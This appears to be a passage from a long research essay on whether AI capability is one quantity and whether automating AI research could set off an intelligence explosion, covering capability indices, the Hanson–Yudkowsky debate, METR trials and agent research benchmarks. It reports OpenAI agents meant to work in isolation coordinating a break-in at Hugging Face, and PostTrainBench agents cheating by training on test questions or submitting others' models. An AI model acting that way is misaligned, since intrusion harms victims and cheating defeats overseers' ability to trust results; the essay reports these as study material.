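Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, goes further and gives every model a single capability score. This is harder than averaging test results, because few models take every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join the benchmarks together with a formula:

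score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts α_b(C_m − D_b) into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so they would score about 17% and 93% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4.

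Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variance. This good fit is unsurprising because Epoch's benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as maths and coding.

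But the method assumes a single scale, and Ho and colleagues say it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures capability. As long as the slopes are positive, the formula predicts that the more capable model will score higher on every benchmark. The method therefore assumes, before any data are fitted, that the models can be ranked in a single order. Y's better writing in the example above would count as an error in the fit.

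The units are arbitrary as well. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale of its published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

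Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the units. On the original scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that the model can complete at a given success rate. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, so it doubles roughly every four months.

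A change of slope on a fixed scale is more informative. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and could usually detect it within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In the real data, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, several months before reasoning models arrived. After September 2024, progress was slightly ahead of the earlier trend, and Ho and colleagues credit reasoning models only with this later effect. A new kind of model can therefore make the index rise faster, whether or not AI helped to invent that model.

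In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for what the single number misses. He used only benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores from similar cases. The first component explained about half of the variance, much less than in the table above, but the different benchmarks and filled-in scores make a direct comparison unreliable.

Burnham's second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer or carrying out a long task, and negative weights to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. His colleague recognised the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five models at the top were four versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models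 still did better at software than their overall scores would predict, but that the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Profiles of separate abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI separately on ten domains from CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points, and leave out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell. An AI with 100 points would count as AGI.

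GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but three of the ten domain scores did not change, while one rose from 0 to 7. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the profile as jagged, with high scores where knowledge matters most and serious deficits in more basic abilities.

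Adding up domain scores can let strength in one domain hide weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares models under a range of averages, some of which penalise weak domains more heavily. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57% of the maximum, but its geometric average is zero, because that average multiplies the ten domain scores together and GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage. The weakest domain may matter more than the average for predicting when AI could do a whole job.

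Those profiles describe models from 2023 and 2025. Results from late 2026 are uneven in a different way, because the best models lead on different tests. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra is ahead on scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and robotics (79 to 75). Fable is ahead on hard physics problems, factual knowledge and a difficult test of reasoning and knowledge. Their overall order therefore depends on how much weight the index gives each test.

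The weights also change. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model 61 on the index on 3 September, but the November article puts it level with a model that scored 57, presumably because the index had changed rather than the model. Only scores from the same edition of the index are safe to compare.

Launch announcements are even less reliable as evidence of unevenness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. This gap doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because a harder set of problems would have lowered the first score. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar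 puzzle environments, with software that included OpenAI's own features, and 62.7% with the neutral version.

A human baseline gives such numbers a common reference point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. The resulting profile would show in which faculties a system is above the median person. This would give "uneven" a definite meaning, but the paper's example profiles are hypothetical.

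### What a strong first factor leaves open

Language models are not independent test-takers in the way that people roughly are. As Krakauer points out, developers train them on overlapping internet text, build each one to improve on the last, and optimise for benchmarks they already know. Coding and biology scores might then correlate because every company collects more data on both each year, but a general ability that helps with both would produce the same correlation.

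The choice of benchmarks also makes scores more likely to agree. A good benchmark needs tasks that people can score easily and reliably, and Ho and colleagues think theirs are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Deciding which of twenty research projects deserves next year's computing budget is much harder to score, because nobody finds out for months whether the choice was right. If AI were poor at such decisions, a set of short tests could miss it completely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* similarly criticises many current benchmarks for measuring the same thing.

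More fundamentally, correlations across models don't measure how good the models are at each skill. If we subtracted 25 points from every writing score in the first table, all five models would be much worse at writing, but standardising would remove the change, so the correlations and the 84% would stay the same. The general factor in AI could therefore be arbitrarily strong even if every model were brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at something most people find easy.

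A skill that no model has is even harder to detect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage. If every model scored 0, the scores would not vary and the domain would drop out of the analysis. Yet the missing skill could become a bottleneck in research, however high the models scored on everything else.

The statistics support a limited version of the single-quantity assumption, which is that one number summarizes well how existing models differ on existing tests. Zhu checked this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three-factor advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods, so the extra factors add little at best. But these results don't put people and AI on a common scale, and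 they don't guarantee that the skills needed for AI research will all arrive together.

It also doesn't show what would happen if AI took over the research. Burnham describes two possibilities that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep world", one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent world", models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them.

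An intelligence explosion would look very different under these two views. If the deep view is right, AI that improved itself at AI research would also become much better at law, medicine and persuasion, and one curve would describe its progress fairly well. On the contingent view, automated researchers would have to work on each ability separately, and abilities they neglected might not improve. Burnham thinks the Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product. He suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have seen.

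## Observations of how AI is built: one system or many?

Even if all of a model's skills improved together, one model might not be able to set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for years. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, most of their debate appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and they debated live at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011.

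Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that one AI, perhaps running in somebody's basement, could improve itself until it out-thought everyone else. Hanson calls this a local explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which a single AI system and a small team start with tiny resources by world standards, find a big innovation in software architecture and use it to improve quickly. Hanson doubted that a handful of insights could make that much difference.

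### Can AI projects share their improvements?

Yudkowsky based his case on the claim that, throughout history, whatever made the improvements stayed almost constant itself. Natural selection produced better and better animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how selection worked. People invented writing and science, but these barely changed the human brain. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own source code would break this pattern, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. A weak AI would gain nothing from this ability, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to redesign its own brain.

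Hanson answered with economic history. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates much more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three jumps were about the same size. He guessed that industry took off because networks of specialists formed once the economy was large and dense enough. He also pointed out that a system able to change its own design may lack the wisdom to change it well.

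In their exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about farming than about anything else. Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how quickly designs improve, but he agreed that farming mattered because it provided a hundred times as many brains and enough spare food to support specialists. This is a large concession, because more minds and more specialisation can speed up improvement even if nobody redesigns a mind.

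Hanson tends to see intelligence as a large collection of parts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggests that an insect's intelligence is mostly the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. If AI is like that, no project can build every part alone, and it matters a lot whether projects can trade parts.

Yudkowsky thought AI systems mostly couldn't share what they learned. The AI programs of 2008 had so little in common that he found it hard to imagine any two of them doing so. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge on a few, after which sharing gets easier.

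*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores their predictions, calls Hanson the clear winner on this question. Almost all leading systems now use one neural network design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with language, speech and images alike. Developers can adapt a language model to handle pictures without much difficulty. They can also average the learned numbers inside two variants of an image generator and get a sensible mixture of both. The essay also sides with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a roughly human-level mind, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computation.

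Yudkowsky did better on two other questions. He expected AI to arrive before emulations of scanned human brains, and he dismissed Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, which Hanson considered promising. Cyc's failure matters for the single-system objection because Hanson had expected projects to import one another's stores of knowledge. Developers instead trained general models, each of which learned most of that knowledge directly from text.

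### Services, civilisations and societies of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to the self-improving agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes advanced AI as a large set of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or testing a program. Services can also develop new services. One could propose designs, another could generate training data and a third could check the results, while people decide what to build. AI research would speed up as services took over more of its steps, though no service would have to rewrite itself.

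Drexler accepts the feedback loop but argues that it doesn't require a single agent. His account shows that this is possible, but not that developers will avoid building general agents. They have a commercial reason to build them, because a customer would rather give a whole job to one agent than connect twenty services.

François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, rejects much more of the argument. He writes that no person has ever built an AI smarter than themselves, and that if one is ever built, it will be the work of civilisation, drawing on billions of brains, thousands of years, and all our accumulated books and computers. In his view, an AI would be one more contributor to this process and, like any individual person, could not design an AI smarter than itself. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, but Chollet thinks its progress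 is roughly linear, because whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck, and larger systems are harder to coordinate.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky treats a hundred coherent agents as equivalent to one. He also argues that we can't infer what every mind needs from what people need. Go players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of playing against itself. Against the claim that progress is linear, he points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially.

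AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation's accumulated work. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can play a game of Go in moments and determine exactly who won, while a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

Yudkowsky's other example is a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. He takes this to show that human minds combine badly because they can only communicate through slow speech and writing. But the match also challenges his claim that a hundred agents are equivalent to a single powerful one. If thousands of players can lose to one person, that equivalence holds only when the agents coordinate very well, and how well AI agents coordinate is an empirical question.

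In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence comes from coordination. All three have posts at Google. They call the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They say that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of group. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing moved some of it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

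Their more surprising evidence comes from single models. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Evans and his co-workers found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. After prompting for this kind of conversation and amplifying it, they concluded that it causes the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes the behaviour more common.

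This is good evidence that arguing helps models reason, but weak evidence that AGI must be a society of separate systems, because one model writes every side of the debate. If intelligence needs a social process, DeepSeek-R1 seems able to run one by itself.

Evans and colleagues are more persuasive about how agents interact. An agent with a hard task can now start copies of itself, give each a subtask and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of these groups. They also say the intelligence explosion is "already here", but they use the term for a change in how minds work together, which could happen without compressing years of AI progress into months.

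### One model, one running copy or one developer

A "single" AI system can mean one model, one running copy of a model, or one developer. A model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. A developer can run many copies from the same weights at once, much as many people can run the same word processor. If one developer ran a million copies of one model, they would count as one system if we count models or developers, but as a million if we count running copies.

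General models now do much of the work that once needed separate programs. In 2008, software for translation, speech recognition and chess had almost nothing in common. A leading model in 2026 can write code, solve research-level mathematics and operate a computer. This counts against the idea that AGI will be assembled from thousands of narrow programs, though general models often use specialised tools.

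A group of general models could still do more than any one of them, since they have different strengths. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI might first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that fall short of AGI individually but delegate each task to the agent best at it. An agent that plans well but codes poorly could hand its coding to one that codes well. The patchwork would still fail at anything that none of its members could do.

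The evidence on running copies of AI clearly favours many systems over one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that staff at leading AI companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. Many copies can evidently act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents from a group of roughly 1,200 coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents in the group were supposed to work in isolation.

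Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

No AI developer has a secure lead. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, but the top position has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times since 2023, when GPT-4 led for a long period. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

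This fits Hanson's picture of rival projects that learn from one another, but a lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability if progress speeds up. If AI research became ten times faster at the leading company while its rivals still took three months to copy each advance, that three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

The lag could also grow. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so the leader could benefit from an improvement before outsiders know it exists. Ideas also spread when human researchers leave to join or found a competitor, which AI systems doing research presumably won't do.

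Whether followers catch up may depend on the skill. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abilities that have an upper limit, when measured in the terms we care about, from abilities that don't. Cheap models eventually get close to the limit if there is one, so the ability spreads. A few wealthy developers are likely to keep their lead in abilities without a limit, which matters for the concentration of power. The paper gives software engineering as an example that could fall on either side, and the same seems true of AI research.

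### How a group of systems could form the feedback loop

The feedback loop requires AI to build better AI, but no single system has to improve itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes future systems that could carry out the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building and testing new models.

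Suppose a company divides this work among 10,000 copies of its best model. Some suggest changes to the training method, others write code for experiments, and others check the results for mistakes. The company trains its next model with the changes that worked, then gives the same jobs to 10,000 copies of the new model. If the new model is also cheaper to run, the company can afford 20,000. None of the original copies got smarter, but the new group is larger and better at research.

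Chan and colleagues write that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Extra copies only help with work that the model can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Efficiency improvements yield more research from the same computing power on tasks that AI has already taken over, while capability improvements let AI take over more tasks. In his model, a software-driven intelligence explosion needs both to happen fast enough, and neither can make up for a lack of the other.

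The loop could also run through several companies. One might publish a better training method, a second might use it to build a better coding model, and the first might buy access to that model for its own research. Progress across the industry would accelerate even though no company's systems improved themselves in isolation. However, rivals that keep secrets waste effort because each has to make the same discovery separately.

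### Duplicated effort and work that has to wait

Copies of one model can waste effort in the same way. If there are 100 ideas worth testing this month and each researcher picks one at random, ten researchers will test between nine and ten different ideas on average, a hundred will test about 63, and a thousand will test practically all 100. With a shared list, a hundred researchers could test every idea without overlap, but in a group of a thousand, the other 900 would still have to wait for the first results to suggest new ideas.

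Economists often summarise such losses with an exponent. If research speed is proportional to the number of workers to the power 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large makes research only 10 times as fast. The result is very sensitive to the exponent:

| Growth in workforce | Speed-up at exponent 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 100-fold | 4 | 10 | 40 |
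| 1,000-fold | 8 | 32 | 251 |

Nobody knows the right exponent for automated AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a company might pace its work, uses 0.5 for the effect of research computing power, so quadrupling that power doubles the speed of research. Yudkowsky considered a related case in his reply to Chollet. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers didn't speed up to match, progress might be 50 times faster, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57.

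An exponent of 0.5 slows an explosion but doesn't rule it out. Suppose r, the returns to research effort, is 1.5, based on a period of steady growth in which software efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of the workforce. Each doubling of the workforce multiplied speed by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Since growth stayed steady, improvements must have become 1.41 times harder to find over those 1.5 doublings of efficiency, or 1.26 times harder per doubling.

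After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes 1.26 ÷ 1.41, or 0.89, times as long as the last. Without duplicated effort, the factor would be 0.79 for the same r. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 6.3 years with duplicated effort and 4.4 years without it. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, because r measured this way already includes the effect of duplication.

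That reasoning assumes that the exponent stays at 0.5 however large the workforce gets. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then probably repeat the process several times.

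He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the usual growth models. It covers everything that helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. The scarcer of the two, researchers or the technology for using them, limits how much research gets done. If today's tools can support only 10,000 agents at once, a million agents will make no more progress than 10,000.

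The outcome after automation depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. We can't infer which case applies from past growth in software efficiency, because the ceiling rarely mattered when researchers were scarce.

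Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. The first is that some work has to happen in order. Many of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily finish any single run sooner. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that some of the mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making that AI has to do consists of dependent steps that can't be run efficiently in parallel.

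The second reason is coordination. AIs that do research have big advantages here, since a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, and copies can share code and experiment logs, all without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. He says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. AI teams are much less varied than human ones for now, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

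He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, partly because individual AI researchers could also get better at choosing what to work on. His argument mainly weakens confident forecasts of the timing. Because it concerns the number of workers, it applies equally to a million copies of one model and to a thousand rival projects.

Current agents seem to run into limits of this kind sooner than people do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes them as better than people on small research budgets and worse on large ones, so the returns to spending more diminish faster for agents. This comparison doesn't isolate the ceiling, because a larger budget can pay for longer attempts as well as for more agents. Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small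 language model train faster, with the same deadline, and see when extra agents stop helping. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far the ceiling moves.

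## Controlled experiments: does AI speed up research before it matches people?

Limits on parallel work matter most once AI does nearly all the research. Christiano's 2018 argument is about the years before that. It assumes that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. If both are true, the worse version will already be transforming the world when the better one arrives. His claim that the feedback loop will start weakly is one application of this argument.

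Christiano measures takeoff by economic output. He calls it slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in four years at 19%, and in one year at 100%, so even his slow takeoff would be an upheaval. He expects a slow takeoff, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

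### Can one missing ability make the rest useless?

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has precursors but denies that the precursors have to be useful. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower.

He also compares self-improvement to a chain reaction in a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a group of 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the group will have grown to about 22 million. A tiny change in the pile therefore greatly changes its output, and an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by only a month.

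But the difference takes thousands of generations to become large. After ten generations, the two groups of neutrons differ by only 2%. Piles seem to have a sharp threshold because neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. Training a leading AI model can take months, so the analogy works only if AI can go through many rounds of improvement quickly.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can add many abilities at once. That seems right, but nobody could supply the abilities that chimpanzees lacked, whereas a researcher can choose the experiments for an AI that can only code them. A missing ability makes AI useless for research only if people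 can't easily supply it, for example because checking the AI's work takes as long as doing the work themselves.

Experiments can test the premise that imperfect AI is already useful for research, but they cannot test a forecast about world output. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until very late in any case, because regulation and bureaucracy delay the use of new technology.

### METR's trials with software developers

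AI slowed down one group of programmers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

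Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split one job into several. METR's trial avoids this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

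Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. They were free not to use AI, so they must often have misjudged when it would help, although some may have accepted slower work because it took less effort.

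Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial covered general software development, which is only part of AI research.

METR (2026) began repeating the trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
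| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

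A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 80% of the time on three of them and 5% on the rest, or 27.5% overall. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), got a 20% speedup by deliberately choosing values that lean high. However, developers refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that AI helps, because the first 16 developers were sure it helped while it was slowing them down.

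AI probably went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up modestly within about a year. The experiments provide little evidence about models released since February 2026, and no direct evidence about staff at AI companies, who have better access to new models and may use them differently.

### Research tasks with a clear score

Other experiments give AI agents a research problem and compare their results with people's. METR researchers built an early example, RE-Bench, in 2024. It automatically scores agents and human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits.

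*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger part of AI development, post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to continue text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 chip (a powerful AI processor) and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. It has to find its own training data and choose a method. The experiments used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, coding, science, creative writing, health advice and the use of software tools.

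The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. The base models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. In ten hours on one chip, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This is impressive because official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, but the agent only had to raise one score, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. Nobody gave human experts the same ten hours and the same narrow goal, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the agents are better or worse than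 people at this job.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma to write code and began with about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours to train on. The agent had less than ten. After losing almost six hours to the failed attempt, it cut the data to a tenth, fixed a missing file and raised Gemma's score from 0 to 37%. Its use of Claude cost less than $5. Other agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that somebody else had already post-trained. When Rank and colleagues' automated judge detected cheating, the run received only the base model's score.

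Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an average of 36.5% with the base model Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. These figures cover only one base model, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages over four. The agent's version was again better at function calling (93.5% against 84%) and far worse at creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%), where a program can't simply check whether an answer is correct.

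Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a narrower task that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

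This is strong evidence that AI can be superhuman at one step of research before it matches people at all of them. But research as a whole would speed up less than 52-fold, because the other steps would take as long as before. If running this code took up a fifth of a project's time, the 52-fold speedup would make the whole project only 1.24 times as fast. Code that a company has already spent years optimising would presumably also leave less room for improvement.

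Anthropic's test of automated alignment researchers, published in April 2026, gave agents more freedom. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that people will face if AI becomes more capable than they are. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed all of their own experiments and shared findings, closed 97%.

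The agents worked a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the experiment doesn't show that they were better per hour. They used about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 an hour, which is cheap for research labour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a good score on the small version of a problem may be worth much less to the company than it appears.

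### Open-ended research questions

An AI agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise a score, but many research questions have no such score. To test agents on questions like these, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

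One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude, additional money for chips, and use of the open web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

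The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

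The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The main problem was the agents' execution. Their initial ideas resembled the authors' own first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and then presented the weak negative results as findings. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

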